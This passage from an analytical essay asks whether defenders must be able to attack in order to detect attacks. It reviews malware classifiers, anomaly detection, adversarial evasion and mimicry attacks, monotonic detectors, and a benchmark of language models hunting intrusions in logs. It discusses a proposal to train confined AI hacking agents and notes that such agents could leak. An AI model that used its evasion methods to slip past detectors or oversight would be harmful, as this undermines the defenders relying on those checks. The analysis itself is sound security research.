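High scores on old data can also mislead. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random into training and test sets, so Drebin could train on apps that appeared after the ones it was tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set. A detector in actual use can't train on future apps, so it may have to classify malware from families it wasn't trained on.

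Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters on 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With random splits, Drebin scored 0.91. Trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, it scored 0.58. MaMaDroid, another Android classifier, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. In the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024), Kan, McFadden and colleagues repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from five years, and Drebin fell from 0.85 to 0.47. They found less change over time in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures don't represent all malware.

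The classifier from Joyce and colleagues held up well over the 12 weeks after its training period, but did worse on 75 malware families with no examples in training. It scored 0.90 for those families and 0.997 for all the test files, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Part of the gap arises because the new families made up less than 1% of the files in their test, and precision falls when targets are rare. Drebin also did poorly on malware families missing from its training data. Ten examples of a family were enough to raise its average detection rate by more than 25%.

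According to *Trident* (2026), the usual remedy is for experts to label new samples periodically and for developers to retrain the classifier on them. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that these labels often arrive late. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the files themselves, without waiting to see how the classifier performs. Even regular updates may not be enough. In tests for *MARD* (2026), an Android classifier updated this way kept an F1 of about 0.90 from 2017 to 2019, then fell to 0.71 in 2021.

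MARD, a system of several AI agents that reason about what an app is trying to do, stayed above 0.84 throughout. This is some evidence that detection based on an app's purpose stays reliable longer than detection based on statistics about its contents. The comparison didn't measure the ability to attack, so the result isn't evidence for it. The agents' underlying models may also have been trained on text about malware from 2021 and earlier, an advantage the older classifiers didn't have.

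### Does a label count as recognition?

A classifier that relies on so many indirect signs may be recognizing packers and certificates that tend to come with malware, rather than malware itself. This is clearly true of some classifiers. Raff and colleagues found that when nearly all the harmless training files came from a Windows installation, models learned to recognize "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". The Adobe Malware Classifier, which used seven features and mostly Windows files as its harmless examples, may have had the same problem. When Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER's test files, it flagged 53% of the harmless ones, though they couldn't rule out that it was out of date.

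But people use indirect signs too. An analyst who distrusts an unsigned program from an unknown company is often right, and we wouldn't normally deny that the analyst had detected something. A fairer test is whether the verdicts remain accurate when the files come from a different source. The Adobe classifier failed that test, while MalConv did reasonably well, scoring 94.0% on files from an independent source and 90.9% on files from the company that supplied its training data. That seems good enough to count as detection, though not very deep detection.

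Drebin gives its user sentences made by filling templates with the items that added most to the score, such as a permission to send text messages. These sentences account for the score but don't explain how the attack works, and a legitimate messaging app would need the same permission. Most of Drebin's false alarms were harmless apps that used text messages and sensitive data. So classifiers refute the constitutive reading for detection and, to a lesser extent, for classification. They don't refute it for explaining attacks, or for judging whether code written without malicious intent has a flaw, which none of them attempts.

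### The people behind the labels

None of these classifiers can carry out an attack, but all of them were trained on a very large number of malicious files. EMBER2024's training set alone contains about 1.3 million. Somebody had to decide that those files were malicious, and one can object that the real knowledge of attacks belongs to whoever did.

Most of these datasets get their labels directly from other software. Arp and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Anderson and Roth also relied on scanners, which they say "codify much of this human expertise". Classifiers trained on these labels can learn the scanners' mistakes too. If scanners flag harmless programs because of packing, as they did with the 564 Windows programs, those programs may enter the next training set as malware. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues warn that studies with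 near-perfect results assemble their labels in different ways, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the dataset.

A classifier can also detect more malware than most of the scanners that labeled its training data. Drebin found 93.9% of the malware in its dataset, while nine of the ten scanners used for labeling found less. However, its false-positive rate was 1%, compared with at most 0.3% for the scanners. By design, at least two scanners had already flagged each malicious app, so Drebin had combined their detections and extended them to similar apps, not discovered malware that no scanner could find.

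The objection therefore establishes that classifiers don't show defense as a whole can do without knowledge of attacks. But it doesn't restore the constitutive reading, which is about what the detector itself can do, or show that the labelers need to be able to attack. To label a program malicious, an analyst has to establish that it does harm, for instance by running it in isolation and watching it encrypt files or send data to a stranger. Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterizing one file can take more than ten hours. But the program already exists, and an analyst might characterize it well without being able to write one like it, though none of these studies tested whether the analysts could.

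## Anomaly detection and attacks nobody has described

Anomaly detection does not need the large collections of malware that classifiers need. An anomaly detector learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when the behavior changes, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen or described. If it works well, detecting attacks requires neither the ability to carry them out nor exposure to them.

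Such detectors catch real attacks, but they also raise alarms about many harmless events, and a record of normal behavior doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart.

### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that people who break into or misuse a computer will use it abnormally. Someone guessing passwords causes an unusual number of failed logins, and someone using a stolen account may log in at odd hours.

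Her system reads audit records, the operating system's logs of who did what, to which file or program, and when. It builds a statistical profile of each user's past activity and compares new activity with it. One of her tests uses the mean and standard deviation of past observations. Suppose an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the limit is four standard deviations from the mean, the system raises an alarm when the employee opens more than 80 files in a day. Chebyshev's inequality, a result in probability theory, guarantees that at most 1/4², or 6.25%, of days fall outside such limits, as long as the employee's habits stay the same. The actual share is usually much smaller.

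The profile doesn't refer to any particular attack or vulnerability, and the detector has no exposure to attacks. But its designer has to choose what to count, and uses at least a little knowledge of attacks to do so. Denning counted failed logins because she knew that password guessing produces them.

### Learning a program's habits

Programs behave more consistently than people, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored programs for *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. The full sequence of calls varies from run to run, but short stretches recur.

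Suppose the profile program from the first section normally makes five calls: accept, open, read, send and close. It accepts a visitor's request, opens the profile, reads it, sends it and closes the connection. The detector slides a window of three calls along this sequence and records which calls come one and two places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
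| accept | open | read |
| open | read | send |
| read | send | close |
| send | close | |

One day the program makes the calls accept, open, read, open, close. Every call is familiar, but "open" has replaced "send", and three pairs are missing from the table: "open" right after "read", "close" right after "open", and "open" two places after "open". A sequence of L calls, compared up to k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 5 and k is 2, which gives 2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 3/7, or 43%.

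Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent 112 varied messages through it, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different table entries with six-call windows. They then ran published attacks against it. With eleven-call windows, an attack that added text to protected files produced 5.2% mismatches, and one that overflowed a memory buffer produced between 1.7% and 5.3%. An attack through an old mail alias produced only 0.3%. Two break-in attempts blocked by patches also produced mismatches, at rates of 0.6% and 2.7%.

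The detector had learned nothing about any of these attacks. Forrest and colleagues needed attacks to test it, but not to build it.

They also tested a fault that wasn't an attack, in which two accounts forward mail to each other and the messages loop. It produced 2.3% mismatches, more than the alias attack and one run of the overflow attack, so no threshold on this measure would have caught every sendmail attack and ignored the loop. An administrator would still want to know about the loop, since it can slow the machine down.

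The method also ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. It would therefore miss the path traversal attack on the profile page, because the program makes the same five calls whichever file the visitor requests. Forrest and colleagues also expected the method to miss intruders who use other people's accounts. Attackers can also shape an attack to look normal.

Some recent detectors replace the table with a language model trained on normal logs. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how the model predicts the next log entry and the system raises an alarm if the actual entry isn't among the K most likely. With a smaller K, the detector flags more attacks but also more harmless entries.

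### Why most alarms are false

Most of the alarms from the filter on the profile page were false because attacks were so rare, and anomaly detectors have the same problem. Axelsson analyzed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small site that generates a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious.

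Write I for "the record is part of an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(A|I) is the recall, and P(A|not I) is the false positive rate. Suppose the recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, which sounds low. Then

P(I|A) = 0.00002 × 0.7 / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.014

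The detector flags 14 malicious records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 1.4% of its alarms are real. Perfect recall would raise that share to only 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to one in 100,000, with recall still at 70%, would raise it to 58%.

Axelsson chose that last rate as his target because he guessed that a security officer would ignore a detector if more than about half its alarms were false. Most of the anomaly detectors he reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times the target, though some methods trained on system call sequences came close to it.

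In an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detectors that look for known attacks caught a much smaller share of the attacks that were new to them. Anomaly detection is meant to solve this problem.

Reaching Axelsson's target false positive rate of one in 100,000 takes a lot of normal data. Many detectors set their threshold at the highest score that any harmless item received in a trial period. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) points out that if the trial covered N harmless items and the next one comes from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new item therefore sets off a false alarm with probability 1/(N + 1), so Axelsson's target requires 99,999 harmless items. When Moon and colleagues gave one detector only part of its trial data, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. The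 formula also assumes that future activity resembles past activity, which is often untrue on a busy computer.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had built so many network anomaly detectors while operators used so few. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. That is reasonable only in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, and network traffic varies far too much for that.

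Errors also do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. An analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and a missed attack can be disastrous, whereas a bookshop loses very little by recommending the wrong book.

The most important point in Sommer and Paxson's "Outside the Closed World" is that anomaly detection leaves a "semantic gap". A detector reports that some traffic differs from the usual pattern, but the operator needs to know what the difference means. The answer depends partly on local policy, since a company may ban activity that a university allows. A detector trained only on past traffic has no access to that policy.

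In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on computers belonging to customers of two commercial security services. The detectors link running programs, files and network connections into a graph and look for items that behave unusually. On one computer whose activity changed daily, three of the five had false positive rates above 23% during a week without attacks. Some of the false alarms came from a user who downloaded many images during an online meeting. Others came from a standard Windows process running more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. That activity had appeared in training, but it was rare.

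Anomaly detectors can also miss attacks that behave like ordinary software. One program stole data by loading libraries and opening network connections, as legitimate programs do. Four of the five detectors couldn't reliably distinguish it from normal activity.

Lower sensitivity reduced false alarms but did not improve attack detection. Orthrus, the least sensitive of the five detectors, averaged nine true and nine false alarms on an attack that used cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. That might be enough to start an investigation, though the attack involved almost 32,000 malicious items. Orthrus detected none of the data theft. Nodlink, a more sensitive detector, caught 86% of the mining attack's malicious processes but raised 39,830 false alarms, a false positive rate of 18.5%.

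That number somewhat overstates the work, because the same program can run thousands of times. When Xiao and colleagues counted distinct programs instead, Nodlink's false alarms involved only 321. Axelsson's calculation also counts individual records, so it may be too pessimistic for a system that groups related alarms well.

### Benchmarks that make detection look easier

Published results are often much better than these, partly because of the data. Many studies use recordings of DARPA exercises in which a team attacked computers with fairly simple background activity. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared learned detectors with a plain list of the program names and locations seen in training, using four of these datasets. The list matched or beat the learned detectors they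 selected on key measures of alarm quality. But on the dataset with the most informative logs, a more elaborate model clearly beat the other learned detectors at ranking and finding malicious programs.

A list like that would do badly on many real computers. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each program's activity was new compared with the training data. In the DARPA data, over 96% of programs had less than a fifth of their activity that was new. On a real computer, only about 65% of programs were below that level, and about 20% had activity that was entirely new.

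Scoring rules can also make a detector look better than it is. ThreaTrace has a precision of 93.8% on one DARPA dataset, but Moon and colleagues found that only seven of its 994 alarms were on items labeled as part of the attack. The scoring rule counts every attack item within two links of an alarm as detected, so the 994 alarms counted as detecting 12,847 items. It also doesn't count false alarms as errors if they are equally close to an attack.

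Moon and colleagues also inspected the code of nine detectors and found that four used the attack labels in the test data to choose a threshold or to decide which trained version to report. Besides affecting the scores, this means that detectors supposed to work without exposure to attacks were selected for how well they caught known ones. Guerra and colleagues avoided using the test data, but they still chose versions by their performance on earlier attacks. A defender with no examples of attacks would have to choose a version without knowing how well it catches them.

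*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that users of CIC-IDS2017, a popular network benchmark, and a related dataset have found duplicated data, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that similar flaws in seven popular benchmarks are associated with poor performance in real networks.

Correcting the labels doesn't make the proportion of attacks realistic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and removed duplicates and contradictory entries. That left 1,715,197 network connections, of which 282,293, or about one in six, were attacks. At Axelsson's site, one record in 50,000 is malicious. If a detector had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 95% of its alarms would be real on the benchmark, but only about 0.2%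 would be real at his site.

### What an analyst has to know

Suppose a computer in a finance department sets off an alarm by sending 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. A colleague who knows that the company changed its backup provider yesterday can dismiss the alarm without knowing anything about attacks. Knowledge of the organization can also be enough to confirm that something is wrong. If the company forbids that computer to send data outside, the transfer breaks a rule whatever the reason for it. The alarm on the profile program also reports a broken rule, since nobody may open a file outside the folder.

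Xiao and colleagues found evidence that, for the detector Nodlink, training on local logs matters more than training on logs free of attacks. In the data theft case, the attacker had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the local training data already included the attack. Trained on those logs, Nodlink still caught 95% of the malicious processes, with a false positive rate of 12.7%. When it was trained on clean logs from a test machine, it caught 73%, and its false positive rate rose to 75%. There were only about a dozen malicious processes, so the detection rates are rough, but the difference in false positive rates is large.

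Language models seem to need local knowledge too. In *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025), models without outside information found most anomalies but also flagged many normal entries, and the smaller models flagged nearly everything. Giving the models reference entries for comparison improved precision considerably. Research on logs isn't always about attacks, since a failing disk can also cause anomalies. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026), for example, tests models on four log collections to help keep large systems reliable.

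*From Noise to Signal* (2026) reports a better result for language models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, detected 45 of 51 anomalous scenarios in logs from individual computers and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 normal ones. Wazuh, a conventional security monitor, detected 16 and wrongly flagged 1. With so few normal scenarios, Llama's false positive rate of 8.3% is a rough estimate, but at that rate 1,000 normal scenarios a day would produce 83 false alarms. Llama's training text also presumably included a good deal about attacks, so it isn't an example of a detector with no exposure to them.

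Some false alarms can be eliminated without either kind of knowledge. Xiao and colleagues grouped processes with similar activity and treated the frequent ones as harmless, which cut Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. The risk is that an attack repeated often enough will also be treated as harmless.

When nobody in the organization can account for an event and no rule forbids it, an analyst needs to know something about attacks. In the finance department, it would help to know that thieves often collect files into one archive before sending them out. Xiao and colleagues were testing anomaly detectors, but even they found their real attacks with a detector based on rules about suspicious behavior and then investigated the alarms by hand.

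Knowledge of this kind comes from exposure, and an analyst can get it from reports of past incidents without being able to carry out an attack. In the mining attack, for example, the attacker had encoded the commands so that they looked like random text. Xiao and colleagues gave them to a language model, which decoded them and identified a download of a known mining script. That took familiarity with encodings and mining scripts, but not the ability to break into the server.

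## Detecting attackers who adapt to the detector

Reports of past incidents help less when attackers study a detector and change their attacks to get past it. This is probably the best argument that defenders need to be able to carry out attacks, because the obvious way to find out what an attacker would change is to try to get past the detector.

The argument is right that defenders have to work out how attackers could respond. But they can often do so without producing a working attack, using a description of what an attacker can change and how difficult or expensive each change would be.

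### The price of a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes detection as a game. The defender picks a classifier. The attacker finds the change that gets a malicious item past it with the least effort, and makes that change only if getting through is worth the effort. The defender then picks a new classifier that takes those changes into account.

The attacker replaces an item x with a version x′ that the classifier accepts, choosing the x′ that minimizes W(x, x′), the total cost of changing the item's features. The attacker goes ahead only when W(x, x′) < ΔU, where ΔU is the attacker's gain from getting past the classifier.

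Suppose a detector for ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) adds up points for different features and raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. The features, points and costs in this example are invented.

| Feature | Points | Attacker's cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites many files quickly | +5 | 50 to remove |
| Packed | +2 | 4 to remove |
| Has a help menu | −2 | 1 to add |
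| Has translations | −2 | 2 to add |

A packed ransomware program with no help menu or translations scores 7. Adding both costs the attacker 3 and lowers the score to 3, which is below the alarm threshold. Every other change that evades the detector costs more. If evading the detector is worth 10 to the attacker, they will add the help menu and translations.

The defender can calculate this too. The chance that a malicious program now looks like x′ is the sum of the chances of all the originals that the attacker would turn into x′:

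P_new(x′ | malicious) = Σ P(x | malicious), summed over every x that ends up as x′

Suppose there are 100 of these ransomware programs, and five harmless backup tools that have all four features. Before the attacker adapted, every program with all four features was harmless, so the detector was right to let them through. Afterwards, 100 of the 105 are ransomware, so the defender should flag them all and accept five false alarms.

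The attacker can then unpack the program and add only a help menu, at a cost of 5. The defender could stop this too by ignoring help menus and translations. The ransomware would then score at least 5 unless it stopped rewriting files, which would cost the attacker 50, far more than evasion is worth. But every backup tool that rewrites files quickly would also set off an alarm. The defender can work this out from the table without being able to write ransomware.

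Dalvi and colleagues tested the approach on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary classifier missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. A classifier adjusted to allow for the spammer's changes missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary classifier missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

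These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek object in *Adversarial Learning* that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of the classifier. Assuming perfect knowledge at least errs on the side of caution. The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs is more worrying, since a defender who guesses them wrong could miss an easy disguise.

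The game may also never stabilize. When Dalvi and colleagues ran it for many rounds, the words that spammers added came to look suspicious, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

Attackers can also adapt to anomaly detectors. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied pH, a detector that grew out of Forrest and colleagues' work on system calls. In a mimicry attack, the attacker arranges the harmful calls and pads them with irrelevant ones so that the whole sequence matches the detector's record of normal behavior.

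Wagner and Soto compare security to chess, in which a player must anticipate the opponent's replies. They also point to cryptography, where people accept that anyone who wants to make good codes must first become expert at breaking them. This is close to the claim that learning to recognize attacks requires learning to carry them out.

Their own method only partly supports that claim. They mathematically described all the call sequences that pH would accept and all the sequences that would carry out a particular published attack. A computer then searched for a sequence in both sets and found none. They replaced some of the attack's steps while keeping a similarly harmful result, and the search then found a sequence that would raise no alarm.

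They never built the modified attack. They found the weakness by analyzing the detector and a description of the attack, though they started from a working exploit and clearly knew a lot about attacks. They tested only one attack on one program and didn't measure how practical such an attack would be.

A defender could use the same search to prove that a detector is safe. If the description covers every harmful sequence and the search finds no match, no such attack can get through unnoticed. Writing a complete description is difficult. Wagner and Soto's first description included steps an attacker didn't need, and someone with attacking experience is more likely to notice such a mistake.

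### Changes have to leave a working program

In the ransomware example, the attacker could change each feature separately, but real attackers have to change the program itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four limits on such changes. The attacker must have a way to make the change, and the program must keep its malicious function. The result should also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code, must not undo the disguise.

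One change to a program also tends to cause others. A help menu, for example, needs its own text and code, which might raise or lower the program's score. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions "side-effect features", and attackers generally can't calculate their effect in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real program can evade a classifier only if some permitted change to its features would do so on paper. If the permitted changes include everything a real attacker can do, a defender who shows that none of them works has ruled out every real evasive program without having to build one. This analysis can overstate the threat, because a change that works on paper may not correspond to any working program.

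Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the threat is real. With full knowledge of the Android malware classifier Drebin, they automatically produced malware that evaded it, usually within minutes, and did the same against a hardened version.

### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier, adds the disguised samples that evade it to its training data, retrains it, and repeats. The attack can use a program that produces working malware, or a calculation that changes only the list of features the classifier reads.

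*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared a working attack generator with attacks calculated on paper, using classifiers for malicious PDF files. The generator, EvadeML, rearranges the contents of existing malicious files and runs each version in isolation to check that it still does harm. The calculation did worse at first, partly because it could change features that a real attack depends on.

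Tong and colleagues then prevented the calculation from changing what they call conserved features. A feature is conserved if changing it on its own would break the attack. One example is the part of a PDF that holds the malicious script. One of their classifiers, SL2013, used 6,087 features, of which only eight were conserved. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML found no version that evaded the classifier.

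| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Against working attacks from EvadeML | 96% | 98% |
| Against changes on paper | 62% | 70% |
| Against changes on paper, with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

A short list of things the attacker couldn't change therefore made up most of the difference for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. Finding the list requires examining malicious files, which is a form of exposure, but it doesn't require writing a new attack.

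Training against a working attack also gave narrower protection. When Tong and colleagues tried a different attack, MalGAN, the classifiers trained against EvadeML stopped none of it in most cases, while those trained against simulated changes to a file's features, with the conserved features left unchanged, stopped all of it. MalGAN only adds features, and the researchers didn't turn its output into PDF files, but the result suggests that training against one strong attack can leave a classifier poorly protected against another.

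Conserved features alone aren't enough. A version of SL2013 that used only these features stopped EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%. Tong and colleagues also found a bug in how another classifier read PDF files. Attacks that exploited the bug always defeated the version that used only conserved features. A version that used the other features as well, and was trained against simulated attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged, still stopped 98% of them.

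That bug is good evidence that attack skills are valuable. The list of conserved features depended on the assumption that the detector would read each file correctly, and the researchers exposed the mistake by looking for an attack.

### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Adding something harmless to a program rarely breaks it, while removing something may. A monotonic classifier takes advantage of this difference, because adding features can never lower its score. If S is a program's set of features and T is any set of additions, the score f satisfies

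f(S ∪ T) ≥ f(S)

In the ransomware example, the defender gets this property by ignoring help menus and translations, the two features with negative points. Microsoft explains that attackers routinely pad malware with features typical of clean files, but to evade a monotonic model they would have to remove malicious features.

The drawback is that a monotonic classifier ignores signs that a program is harmless. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained and tested one on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an unrestricted classifier.

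*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. Extra harmless-looking activity can't lower the program's malware score, so the padding in a mimicry attack doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. An attacker might still find a less suspicious way to do the same harm.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind can get malware past it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives two ways to build one. The defender can use any classifier with only features that are hard for an attacker to change, or a monotonic classifier with only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. The paper also shows that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one by processing the features differently. The proof covers only changes of the stated kind, so it wouldn't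 have protected against the bug that Tong and colleagues found.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature of an Android app into 200 numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all features, so adding features can raise these values but never lower them. It then adds these up using weights that can't be negative. MalSets also uses the text of every feature, including those that first appear after training, while most earlier detectors used a fixed list of features.

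Herzog and colleagues compared monotonic and non-monotonic detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month through 2024. A simulated attacker with full knowledge of each detector could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Against every existing non-monotonic detector except RAMDA, the attacker disguised at least 95.7% of the malware that the detector had caught. It disguised 64.4% against RAMDA and none against the monotonic detectors.

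Without an attacker, MalSets had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.48 for the same design without the monotonic restriction. An earlier type of monotonic detector scored 0.24.

The researchers also let the disguised apps enter the monthly updates, which amounts to a kind of adversarial training. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against DRMD, a neural network detector, but stayed at 100% against Drebin. The unrestricted version of MalSets fell to an F1 of 0.37 or 0.30, depending on how far the attacker went to avoid notice, while the restricted version stayed at 0.38. The monotonic restriction therefore hurts detection considerably when no attackers adapt but is worthwhile when all of them do, and real conditions are probably somewhere in between.

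Protecting MalSets required no attack generator, only the assumption that attackers add features. The simulated attacks confirmed what the proof guaranteed. But the proof doesn't cover attackers who remove or obscure malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues didn't test those attacks.

### The case for teaching AI agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues make a broader argument about AI agents, which can change their whole approach as well as a file's appearance. They start from the premise that agents will make tailored attacks cheap enough to use against thousands of small targets. Suppose an attempt costs $1, succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $500 when it does. Ten thousand attempts would then cost $10,000 and bring in about $50,000, even though almost all fail.

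Zhuo and colleagues consider the objections to this that attackers may avoid unreliable tools and that AI progress may stall. They reply that earlier attack tools were also unreliable at first but were still worth using at scale. AI progress hasn't stalled since the paper appeared in February 2026, so the second objection now looks weak.

The fact that attackers can easily try many disguises doesn't by itself show that defenders need to be able to attack. If a detector misses one disguise in 1,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 will get about ten through. But all 10,000 will fail if the attacker can only add features to an attack the detector already catches, and the detector is monotonic, meaning that added features never lower its suspicion score. Such guarantees are more valuable when attackers can make many attempts, and defenders can get some of them without being able to attack.

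The paper's next premise is that safeguards on AI models won't stop attackers. Developers can filter training data, train models to refuse, block harmful outputs or restrict access. Zhuo and colleagues argue that these measures fail against someone running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. They are probably right that a determined attacker can get around the safeguards. But their economic argument implies that attackers respond to costs, so a safeguard that makes attacks more expensive should prevent some of them. And even if every safeguard failed and defenders faced more capable attackers, it wouldn't follow that defenders had to become attackers themselves.

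The crucial premise is that defenders have to exploit flaws in their own systems to predict attacks. Work on spam and malware counts against this as a general claim. Dalvi and colleagues predicted the attacker's changes from a list of costs, and a monotonic detector doesn't require predicting which features an attacker will add. But those detectors deal with a narrow set of possible changes. An attacker moving through a company's network has many options that nobody has listed, and trying attacks may be the best way to discover them.

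Even then, an attacking agent would have to be versatile. The PDF classifiers trained against EvadeML failed against a different attack, and defenders who learn from a single type of agent could fail in the same way. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that training good attacking agents is difficult, partly because detailed records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain.

Their last premise is that defenders can keep these agents confined and still use what the agents discover to train defensive-only agents for release. Developers would test how capable each attacking agent is, use the result to decide where it may run, and record everything it does.

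This is in tension with the paper's criticism of access controls, which is partly that restricted models can leak or be copied. An attacking agent could leak too, and would be more dangerous than most of the models those controls protect. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping such agents in responsible hands is a significant challenge, but they suggest addressing it with more access control.

The released agents may also not be purely defensive. They would have learned from successful attacks, and they would also find the root cause of a flaw and write a test that fails if the flaw returns. An agent that can do this may already be able to carry out some of the attacks, and the paper reports no experiment that checks whether it can.

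## Language models searching logs for intrusions

In tests on system logs, language models that are good at breaking into systems often aren't good at noticing that somebody else has broken in, although newer models do much better than the best-known result suggests. These results matter because the argument for teaching AI agents to hack assumes that attack ability helps with defense.

### A test that every model failed

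In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested threat hunting, which means looking for intruders without an alarm to start from. They took recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows computers, changed the times and names, and combined the recordings into simulated campaigns. An agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and searches it by writing queries. It must submit the exact time of each malicious event, with no hints about where to look.

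Five models searched logs from 26 attack campaigns for malicious events. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average, and no model found all of them in any run. Yet Opus 4.6 was good at carrying out attacks for a model of its time. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses it as a reference point for what leading models could do on cyber tasks in February 2026.

The authors work for Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations, and Kumar is its chief executive. In its press release, Simbian argues that models need a "sophisticated harness", meaning software around the model that supplies context and structures the search. It also reports 95% accuracy for its own product, but that figure comes from customers' networks and the release doesn't define accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 3.8%. Simbian benefits if models fail on their own, though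 this doesn't make the paper's result wrong.

The press release also gives a much higher figure for Opus 4.6, an average of 46% of the evidence detected per tactic. Tactics are the categories of attacker behavior in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as collecting data or moving to other computers. The company's figures cover 11 models and the paper's cover five, but this doesn't explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 has both a high and a low score in the larger round of tests. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* lists them as a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of malicious events found. The 3.8% and the 4.49% are therefore probably the same measure in two rounds of testing, and the 46% measures something else.

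Averaging by tactic can't produce such a gap by itself. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its best tactic and 25% on data collection. If 25% was its lowest score and these were shares of individual events, it would have found at least about 25% of all events. The coverage score must count something broader, probably whether the agent found any evidence of a particular attack step. For example, if a malicious script leaves 200 log records and the agent flags eight of them, it has noticed the script while finding only 4% of the events.

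A few records are enough to raise an alarm, so the 3.8% understates how well the models detect intrusions. Removing an intruder takes a fuller picture, and the coverage score suggests the best model missed more than half of it. Chona and colleagues set the pass mark at 50% on every tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that mark on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, which are shared patterns that security teams use to flag suspicious log records. A program that only applied the same rules to the database couldn't carry out an attack. It should still find nearly all the malicious events, more than any of the models did, though it might also flag some innocent ones.

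### The same models as attackers and defenders

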